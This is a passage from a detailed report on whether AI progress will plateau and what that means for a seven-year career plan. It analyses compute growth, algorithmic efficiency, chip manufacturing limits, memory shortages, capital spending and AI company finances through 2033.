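# Will AI progress plateau, and how should the answer shape a long career plan?

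## What a plateau would be, and what drives AI progress

An AI plateau is a period of years in which the best AI systems gain little new ability. Forecasters disagree about whether one is coming. The question matters even to people who do not work in AI, because it affects any plan that runs for many years. Suppose a person is deciding at the end of 2026 whether to start seven years of training, such as a medical degree and the first years of a specialty, or a master's degree and a doctorate, and would finish at the end of 2033. To judge whether the training is worthwhile, the person compares what doctors or researchers do and earn now with the alternatives. This comparison relies on the stagnation assumption, a seldom-stated premise that the AI of 2033 will be about as capable as the AI of 2026.

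The same habit turns up in public debate. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours last updated in October 2026, says that people discussing how society should adapt to AI often imagine only wider use of today's systems. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do almost all mental work better than people.) Over the past seven years, that assumption would have been far off. In 2019 OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. By October 2026 AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, many of them decades old. The next seven years may not bring as large a change, and AI progress may yet stagnate. But stagnation is a forecast, and anyone who builds a career on it needs some idea of what would have to happen for it to come true.

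### Four meanings of the word

People use "plateau" for at least four different things, with different consequences for a career.

One kind of plateau is a halt, in which the best systems stop improving. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, describes a halt in which the most capable systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. It compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound. In this scenario, AI in 2030 would complete software tasks that take a human expert four hours, succeeding at least half the time. AI had already passed that mark in the month the paper came out. METR, a research group that measures the length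 of the tasks AI can complete, put the figure at 12 hours by February 2026, and 80,000 Hours gives more than 16 hours for September. So the halt did not begin in 2025. One could still begin in 2027, but from a much higher level.

In a slowdown, ability keeps rising but at a clearly lower rate. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of antibiotics, which researchers discovered quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s and then more rarely once they had exhausted the easy finds. In their version of an AI slowdown, each doubling of the task length that AI can handle takes 30% longer than before. AI could still be very different by the time a trainee graduates. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) scores AI capability in 2030 from 1 to 5, and even a score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. In its two slowest scenarios, AI writes nearly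 all code by 2030 but remains weak at open-ended work. Both the OECD paper and the British one present a range of scenarios without assigning probabilities to them.

A permanent ceiling would mean that AI of the present kind can never pass a certain level, however much time and money its developers spend. That is a stronger claim than saying progress has halted. The "Plateau" scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* comes close to describing a ceiling, with AI reaching technical limits and settling into useful but narrow applications. But a halt is poor evidence of a ceiling. According to 80,000 Hours, much of the field looked dead in the early 2000s, until researchers combined ideas from the 1970s and 1980s with far more data and computing power. Similarly, the Government Office for Science warns that developers would keep looking for new designs after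 a future slowdown, and that a sudden breakthrough could catch institutions off guard. Someone who finishes training in 2033 may work until the 2070s, so a five-year halt would affect their career very differently from a permanent ceiling.

The word can also refer to adoption, meaning how much AI is used rather than how capable it is. Employers may hold back because of the law, liability, public distrust or the trouble of reorganising, even while the systems keep improving. The Government Office for Science treats capability and adoption as separate uncertainties for this reason, and allows that high capability can coexist with low adoption. Adoption can also continue after capability stops improving. In the halt that Hobbs and colleagues describe, companies continue to spread and refine the AI they already have. A medical student who sees little AI on the wards therefore cannot conclude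 that AI has stopped improving, and even if it did stop, the wards could still change.

It is clearest to keep "plateau" for the halt in ability and to give the other three their own names.

### How developers make a model more capable

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, called pretraining, the network predicts missing or following pieces of text and other data. The training procedure compares each prediction with the real piece and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the next prediction is likely to be more accurate. This repeats over trillions of pieces of data. Training compute is the amount of calculation in the whole process. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data, and developers have raised both by a factor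 of about two and a half each year since 2010.

Developers pay for this because of scaling laws, measured regularities that link a model's error to its compute, size and data. Each time a developer multiplies the compute by ten, the error falls by a predictable amount, and scores on many tests have risen steadily as the error has fallen. Going from 10 units of compute to 100 brings about as much improvement as going from 1 to 10 did, at ten times the expense. Steady progress therefore needs exponential growth in inputs, which is the basic reason to expect a slowdown at some point. Hobbs and colleagues stress that scaling laws are trends in past data, which theory partly explains but does not guarantee.

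A pretrained model continues text, often badly. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. In an early form of this, human raters judged which answers were most useful. A newer form uses verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, the program checks the final answer, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI used this method to turn an existing model into o1 in 2024, when many commentators thought that progress had stalled. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with a doctorate in the field can mostly answer and others cannot, even with half an hour of web searches. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did only slightly better on it than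 random guessing, while o1 got 70% right, about level with the experts.

Running a trained model also takes computation, called inference compute. Models use more of it when they reason longer, and OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising with up to 100 times the usual amount. Developers have since built agents, which combine a reasoning model with memory and tools. An agent makes a plan, takes a step, records the result and revises the plan, repeating until the task is done.

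AI agents can seem to have plateaued while they are still improving. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a twenty-step task on about 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds on about 82%. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like years of useless agents followed by a sudden jump, and someone who saw only the early years would mistakenly report a plateau.

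The remaining ingredient is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it through the training compute that a developer needs to reach a fixed level of ability: when the requirement halves, efficiency has doubled. By their figures the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which works out at roughly 2.5-fold a year. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, argues that much of the gain may come from better training data and not from cleverer algorithms. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in the field.)

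### Hardware limits and software limits

Limits on progress fall into two groups, according to whether they restrict the amount of compute or what developers get out of it.

Limits on computing power include the output of chip factories, the machines inside those factories, data centres, electricity, and the money to pay for all of it. In practice, many of these limits are delays. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer needs about half a year to buy chips, but that a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build.

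Software limits restrict how much ability a model gains from a given amount of compute. Useful data may run short, training methods may fail on tasks whose results are hard to check, or new ideas may become harder to find. Data counts as a software limit because better data lets a model reach the same ability with less compute, which is an efficiency gain. The two groups are connected, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Some things that could stop progress belong to neither group, such as strict regulation, an agreement among developers to slow down, or a war over Taiwan, where the leading AI chips come from.

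### What happens when one driver weakens

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. 80,000 Hours uses growth rates of fourfold a year for compute and threefold a year for efficiency. Together these make effective compute grow 12-fold a year, which means a developer can do what would have taken 12 times last year's compute with last year's methods. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a slightly higher growth rate for the training compute of leading language models, at fivefold a year since 2020.

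Now let compute growth fall to 1.5-fold a year, which 80,000 Hours thinks possible from 2029 if chip-making machines become the bottleneck, and leave efficiency growth at threefold. Effective compute then grows 4.5-fold a year. It would be natural to think that progress has dropped by more than half, from 12 to 4.5. But if equal multiplications of effective compute bring equal gains in ability, then ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and the gain in a year is proportional to the logarithm of that year's growth factor:

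new pace ÷ old pace = log 4.5 ÷ log 12 = 1.504 ÷ 2.485 ≈ 0.61

Progress runs at about 61% of its former pace. The table applies the same calculation to other cases, and its last column shows what the person with the seven-year training would see in each.

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Pace of progress | Seven years bring as much as … at the old pace |
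|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 100% | 7 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 61% | 4.2 years |
| 4-fold | none | 4-fold | 56% | 3.9 years |
| none | 3-fold | 3-fold | 44% | 3.1 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.25-fold | 33% | 2.3 years |

Losing one driver slows progress without stopping it. Even if compute stopped growing, better methods would keep AI improving at a little under half its old speed. The bottom row, where both drivers weaken badly, still isn't a plateau. By the time a trainee in that world graduated, AI would have improved about as much as it did in the 2.3 years up to the end of 2026. That period began in late summer 2024, just before the first reasoning models.

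In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They built the scale without any assumption about compute, but ability still rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on this scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. That is a little over half of the gain, compared with 44% in the table. The uncertainty around the 0.3 is wide (0.1 to 0.5), but the two shares are at least of the same order of magnitude.

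The threefold figure for efficiency is less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold a year, by taking the fall in the price of running openly available models and removing the part due to cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's best guess is nearer tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Anywhere in that range, the same fall in compute growth would slow progress but not stop it, leaving it at between 53% and 81% of its old pace.

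A more serious weakness is that the second row of the table treats the two drivers as independent. If efficiency gains come largely from growing compute, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests, both drivers would weaken together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the pace of progress as strictly proportional to the growth rate of compute, which in this example would mean a pace of about 29%.

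No row of the table is enough to produce a true plateau. For that, either effective compute would have to stop growing almost entirely, or further effective compute would have to stop producing new ability. This report therefore starts with chips, then covers the money, electricity and construction time needed to use them, since these decide how fast compute can grow. Training data and training methods come next, because a failure in either could break the link between effective compute and ability. The report then considers how far better algorithms can make up for missing chips. It separately checks the record of capability, where a limit that already binds ought to show up. It then uses these answers to estimate how likely a plateau is, considers what one would do to jobs, and returns to the person deciding whether to accept seven years of training.

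## Checking chips: physical limits and manufacturing

The computing power AI developers can buy depends on how good each chip is and how many chips factories make. Engineers might run out of ways to improve chips even as factories make more of them, or there might be too few factories to build good designs.

### How fast chips are still improving

A chip calculates with transistors, tiny switches that let current through or block it. For decades engineers improved chips mainly by shrinking the transistors. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Dennard scaling explains why the extra transistors did not overheat the chip. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. If engineers halve every dimension of a transistor and halve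 the voltage, the capacitance halves and the energy per switch falls to an eighth. The smaller transistor can switch twice as often, and at that rate it uses a quarter of the power. Its area also falls to a quarter, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor that turns on at a very low voltage never turns fully off, and the leaking current wastes power. Since then, adding transistors has produced more heat, and designers have gained speed mostly by placing many calculating units side by side. Graphics chips already worked that way, which is one reason they suit AI.

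Moore's law has slowed. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips. According to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its next generation, A14, will fit close to 20% more transistors than N2 into the same area. A14 is due in volume in 2028, about three years after N2, and at the pace of Moore's law the increase over three years would be about 180%. A14 will also use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, a gain of 10% to 13% a year in work per watt.

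AI chips have improved faster than that. In a 2024 study of the limits on AI training, Epoch AI estimated that operations per watt had grown 1.28-fold a year since 2010. Operations per dollar doubled every two years, or grew 1.41-fold a year. If transistors now contribute only 10% to 13% a year, chip design has to supply the rest. One method is to calculate with less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Designers can halve the number of bits only three more times, to 4, 2 and then 1.

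Better chips account for only a small part of the growth in training compute. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 machines, that growth came mainly from larger supercomputers, the biggest with over 100,000 chips. If chips stopped improving but developers kept raising their spending as before, compute growth would fall from fourfold a year to about 2.8-fold (4 ÷ 1.41). If methods also kept improving threefold a year, progress would continue at about 86% of its old pace.

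### Landauer's limit and why transistors stop short of it

Physics also sets a floor under the energy that ordinary computing needs. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, equal to kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

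An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, some 240 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. But a single multiplication erases many bits. If it erases about a thousand, which is a rough guess, the gap per bit shrinks to about 240,000-fold. This fits the figure of less than a millionfold in *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), a summary by the news site Newsroom America. If efficiency improves 1.28-fold a year, closing that gap would take about 50 years.

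Today's kind of transistor will stop improving well before then, partly because of noise. A signal with barely more energy than Landauer's limit is about as strong as random thermal noise, which would flip it constantly. The chance of a flip falls exponentially as the signal's energy rises, and a signal needs about 80 times Landauer's limit to reduce that chance to one in 10²⁵.

Voltage is a tighter constraint. At room temperature, a conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so a 100,000-fold difference between "on" and "off" takes 300 millivolts. Chips run at roughly 700 millivolts. Energy use scales with the square of the voltage, so even dropping to 300 millivolts would cut it only about fivefold, and the chip would be much slower. Charging the wires between transistors, and between logic and memory, also takes energy, and those wires do not shrink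 in step with the transistors. Going much further would require a different kind of device, such as reversible logic, which avoids erasing bits. Chip efficiency could therefore stop improving within the working life of someone who graduates in 2033, though the slowdown would probably be gradual.

### From wafer to finished chip

AI chips are made with lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto wafers, thin discs of silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. TSMC uses them to produce the logic, the part of the chip that calculates. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic at very high speed. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks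 before a finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before.

In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. When logic runs short, they can outbid the makers of phones and laptops. But there are almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory, so making more AI chips requires more factories for both.

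Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then nearly doubled its packaging capacity, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. Memory ran short next, partly because each chip now carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the earlier H200. Epoch AI calculates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025.

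### Memory is the tightest step in late 2026

Prices are the clearest evidence. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, from November 2026, cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint on DRAM, the memory used in both ordinary computers and high-bandwidth stacks. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, so the average price per unit rose about 4.5-fold. Some of that increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

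Memory makers have also committed up to 70% of their capacity under long-term deals, and contracts with AI and cloud companies run for three to five years (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects the gap between supply and demand to widen next year. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim explains that memory makers want to expand but lack clean-room space, the dust-free halls where chips are made. Only a handful of companies can build such factories, and they are fully booked.

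Packaging capacity is also tight again. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July 2026 that the shortage was limiting customers' growth. Advanced logic may run short next, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, where they compete with other products for wafers. Lithography machines do not yet appear to be limiting production. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he expected no bottleneck in the company's expansion because it plans with its toolmakers well in advance, and an analyst on the same call noted that ASML had just announced more capacity for 2028.

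TSMC says it is building at an unprecedented rate. In *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of the company's October call, 张 (2026) counts nearly 25 construction projects, including an extra 3-nanometre factory due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. But the company did not raise its investment budget again that month, even though it expected more sales (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

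Chipmakers have reason to be careful about building factories. Heim points out that a factory with too few orders can ruin its owner, and that customers tend to overstate what they will need. Wei believes each customer's forecast is honest, but "all the truth together is not a truth". In January, TSMC expected its AI revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage each year for five years. By July, Wei would say only that the figure had become stronger. If each dollar also buys 1.41 times as much computing as the year before, growth at about that rate supports roughly 2.2 times as much computing power each year, or less if part of the revenue growth comes from higher prices.

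### Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030

The 2024 Epoch AI study estimated how large a single training run, the training of one model from start to finish, could be by 2030 under each of four constraints considered separately. It measured size by the number of operations, which was about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

| Constraint | Largest training run possible by 2030 (operations) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
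| Power, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Epoch AI considered all four constraints together and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and enough for training compute to keep growing fourfold a year through the decade. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit reached and chips the second.

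Latency, the least familiar of the four, is the minimum time a step of calculation takes, however many chips share the work. Each layer of a neural network has to wait for the result of the one before. In the networks Epoch AI considered, a layer performs four matrix multiplications in sequence. Training runs through every layer twice, forwards to make a prediction and backwards to work out the corrections, so each layer needs eight multiplications. Each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds to run on a chip, plus another 9.2 for eight linked chips to exchange results. That is 13.7 microseconds per multiplication, or about 110 per layer.

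The training data passes through in batches, and the model has to finish one batch before it starts the next, because each batch changes its parameters. This gives a minimum duration:

shortest possible training time = number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer

Developers can make batches larger so that training needs fewer of them, but beyond a certain size, adding data to a batch does little to improve the model. A larger model needs more layers and more data, so the number of layers and the number of batches both grow. On Epoch AI's assumptions, ten times as much compute raises the minimum training time about 4.6-fold. With batches of 60 million tokens (word fragments) and a delay of 120 microseconds per layer, the largest run that fits into nine months is about 6 × 10³¹ operations. Very large clusters also have to pass results between servers, which raises the delay to about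 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the maximum to 7 × 10³⁰ operations.

Engineers could raise this limit with faster connections, larger servers or fewer layers. Otherwise, training compute growing fourfold a year from its 2024 level would reach the lower end of the latency range around 2032, just before the person in the seven-year training graduates.

Chip supply has so far run ahead of what the study required. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total at 15 million in January 2026. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the total would pass 100 million around the start of 2028.

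Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 successor that Google DeepMind commissioned, again found that the trends could continue. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, and lists chip supply among the more credible reasons for a slowdown. In its figures, training runs grow four- to fivefold a year but the world's stock of AI chips grows only 2.3-fold, a mismatch that matters after 2028. Runs could grow faster than the stock in 2025 because a leading run used just 2.5% of it. At those rates, that share would nearly double every year, to almost 20% in 2028 and about 70% in 2030.

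No developer is likely to get 70%, since rivals also want chips and every developer needs some to serve its users. The 2024 study assumed that one developer would hold between 10% and 40%. So around the end of the decade, growth in training compute should slow towards growth in the stock of chips, even if the factories have no problems. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year and methods improved threefold a year, progress would continue at about 81% of its old pace.

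### How fast chip sales are growing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, the rate was roughly sixfold. Some of the data suggest a further slowdown since 2024, but the trend is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin chips arrive in volume. Supply can still jump for individual buyers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

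Sales add to the stock of chips already running, so a halt in sales growth would slow the growth of that stock but not stop it. If annual sales stayed flat from the end of 2026, the stock would almost double in the first year. Ignoring chips that wear out, it would reach about seven times its present size by the end of 2033. By then it would be growing only about 14% a year.

### Telling a temporary shortage from a lasting one

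Rising prices together with a clear fall in the growth of computing power sold would suggest that chips have become the binding limit. High prices alone would not show this, because buyers may be competing for a supply that is still growing quickly. If growth fell while prices dropped, weak demand would be the likelier cause. Finished data centres with electricity but no chips would also point to a chip shortage, whereas chips sitting in warehouses would point to a lack of power or buildings. TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips do not end up in storage. Another sign of a chip limit would be AI designers taking most of the world's advanced logic chips, as they already do with memory.

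In late 2026 prices have soared, but growth has not clearly dropped below the rate of the past two years. The supply of chips probably keeps growth below what buyers would pay for but does not stop it. Users experience this as rationing. In March 2026 heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reported using up their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Heim's explanation in Scientific American is that AI companies currently prefer limits to higher prices. However, such limits are weak evidence about the world's chip supply, because a developer that ordered too few chips would also have to impose them.

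The length of a shortage matters a lot for a seven-year plan. If compute growth stays at 1.5-fold a year throughout, the seven years bring as much progress as 4.2 years at the old pace, as in the earlier table. If factories catch up after two years and growth returns to fourfold a year, the seven years bring the equivalent of 6.2 years at the old pace.

A shortage is temporary if more money can end it once new factories open, as happened with packaging in 2025. The memory shortage also looks temporary, though it will take longer to end. Han calls it structural, but the long contracts make it safer for manufacturers to build, and Wei put one memory company's gross margin at 86%, a strong reason to expand. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk of overcapacity later. A shortage would last only if more money could not speed up some step in production within the period of the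 career plan. That step is most likely to be lithography, because every advanced factory depends on machines from one company, and TSMC does not plan to adopt the next type until 2030.

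## Checking money, electricity and building time

A finished chip adds no computing power until someone has paid for it and installed it in a building with enough electricity. So far AI companies have had the money to push through such limits, as people often point out. But each year a dollar buys only about 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, so training compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if spending keeps multiplying too.

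### How much companies spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together put over $210 billion into capital spending (long-lived assets such as servers and buildings) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* forecast about $50 billion more from Oracle. With Oracle included, the 2026 total is close to the $770 billion that Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* projected by extending the previous few years' growth rate of 70% a year. Spending had therefore not fallen behind its trend by late 2026.

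Some of this money isn't spent on AI, and other companies buy AI chips too. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year. That is almost 1% of world output, or the equivalent of about 3% of US output. Four more years of 70% annual growth would multiply it more than eightfold, to about 8% of today's world output. Spending growth will therefore have to slow well before 2033 unless AI makes the world economy much larger.

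### Revenue and signs of strain

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds together the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, because part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking its rival. Their combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The paper considers whether this was a one-time jump that began when coding agents became good enough in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue made a similar jump after ChatGPT, growing more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. Either way, the two companies' revenue cannot keep tripling every year, because six more years of that would make it as large as today's world economy.

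Anthropic's November filing with the US financial regulator shows how much depends on further growth. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year before, and a net loss of $23.3 billion. It attributes the loss largely to computing costs. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts those costs at 58% of revenue, or about $10 billion, so they cannot explain most of the loss. Other expenses must have been about $30 billion.

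Anthropic's spending commitments are a clearer sign of risk. The company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030. The spending before the end of 2030 averages roughly $105 billion a year, while revenue currently runs at $68 billion a year. If nearly all of that spending goes on compute, revenue would have to average about $180 billion a year to keep compute at 58% of revenue. Anthropic would reach that level within a year if revenue tripled annually, but would need almost four years at 30% annual growth. Much of its revenue also comes from customers without long-term contracts.

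In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, according to 龙's Chinese-language report *IPO前的军备竞赛*. Even if the sale raised $80 billion, that would cover only about nine months of Anthropic's average planned spending, so the company will need either much more revenue or further outside money.

The large cloud companies, which build most of the data centres, are also using up their cash. Epoch AI found that the cash their businesses generate was growing about 23% a year while their capital spending grew 70%, and that on these trends spending would exceed cash generated around the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in that quarter. The trends had put that point in early 2027 for Google's parent, Alphabet, and later that year for Meta. A European fine and a growing stockpile of chips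 contributed to Alphabet's shortfall. These companies remain profitable because their accounts spread the cost of a server over its useful life, about six years at Google. But they increasingly need outside money to expand. According to The Decoder, Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds.

Lenders have been willing to fund large AI building plans. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan. In the largest deal, a separate company borrows $34.5 billion, buys AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic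 stops paying. The lenders accept 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part but charge 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and is repaid last.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but The Information calls capital the main bottleneck, citing estimates that the data centres needed by 2030 could cost almost $7 trillion. Both could be right, because lenders who supply tens of billions now may still refuse trillions later. The guarantees also mean that if demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic's suppliers would have to pay its debts just as their own sales were falling.

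Compute would not immediately stop growing, even in a crash. A year of chip sales at the current rate would almost double the world's stock, so if buyers halved their purchases, the stock would still grow by nearly half in the first year.

### How long the leaders can outgrow everyone else

So far, the leading developers have also been able to grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers had less than half. The rest is used for other companies' models and for tasks such as choosing which posts to show on social media.

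You's illustration gives the top two a 20% share and lets their compute grow fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. As it approaches 100%, the leaders can grow only as fast as total production.

The table repeats the calculation with newer figures. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, close to the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly chip sales in Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. For the leading companies, only spending figures are available. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives fourfold growth for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, so the table uses 3.5-fold for the pair. In the last row, each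 dollar also buys 1.3 times as much compute as it did the year before.

| Assumption | Leaders' compute growth per year | World growth per year | Share reaches 40% after | Share reaches 80% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| New world figure only | 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| New spending figures, price of compute flat | 3.5-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |
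| New spending figures, price of compute falling | 4.55-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |

Counting from May 2026, when You published the illustration, the leaders reach 80% between late 2028 and early 2031. In practice their growth would slow earlier, because Google, Meta and others want the same chips. The dates are also sensitive to prices. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026. If the leaders' price for compute rose 30% every year, their compute would grow only 2.7-fold a year, and they would hardly gain on the rest of the world.

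Once the leaders can no longer take a larger share of the world's compute, continuing their past fourfold annual growth would require total production to grow fourfold a year. With compute getting 1.3 times cheaper each year, spending would have to triple annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $9 trillion in 2029. You thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, but also writes that "there's no reason to expect a progress 'wall' in 2029". Level spending still adds chips, new chips are better than old ones, and developers can keep improving their models on a fixed amount of compute. If the leaders' compute then grew 2.6-fold a year, the same rate as the world's, progress would run at a little over 80% of its old pace, similar to the earlier result for chip supply.

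### If spending stops growing

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) considers a harsher case, in which developers cannot raise their spending further. The system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had about 24,000 chips. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned for 2026, would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips and about 160 times the computing power, or 3.55-fold growth a year. The cost of the largest training systems was rising 2.35-fold a year, and Abilene would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. On that trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov finds borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

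If spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Nesov wrote this before the revenue growth of 2026, and the $140 billion system now looks easier to finance. The $770 billion system still looks out of reach. OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on all its computing by 2030, according to 龙.

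Suppose compute keeps growing fourfold a year until the end of 2028 and 1.4-fold a year afterwards. If methods still improve threefold a year, progress during the last five years of the seven-year training runs at 58% of the old pace, and the full seven years bring as much progress as 4.9 years at the old pace. If progress depends entirely on the growth of compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the seven years bring as much as about 3.2 years at the old pace.

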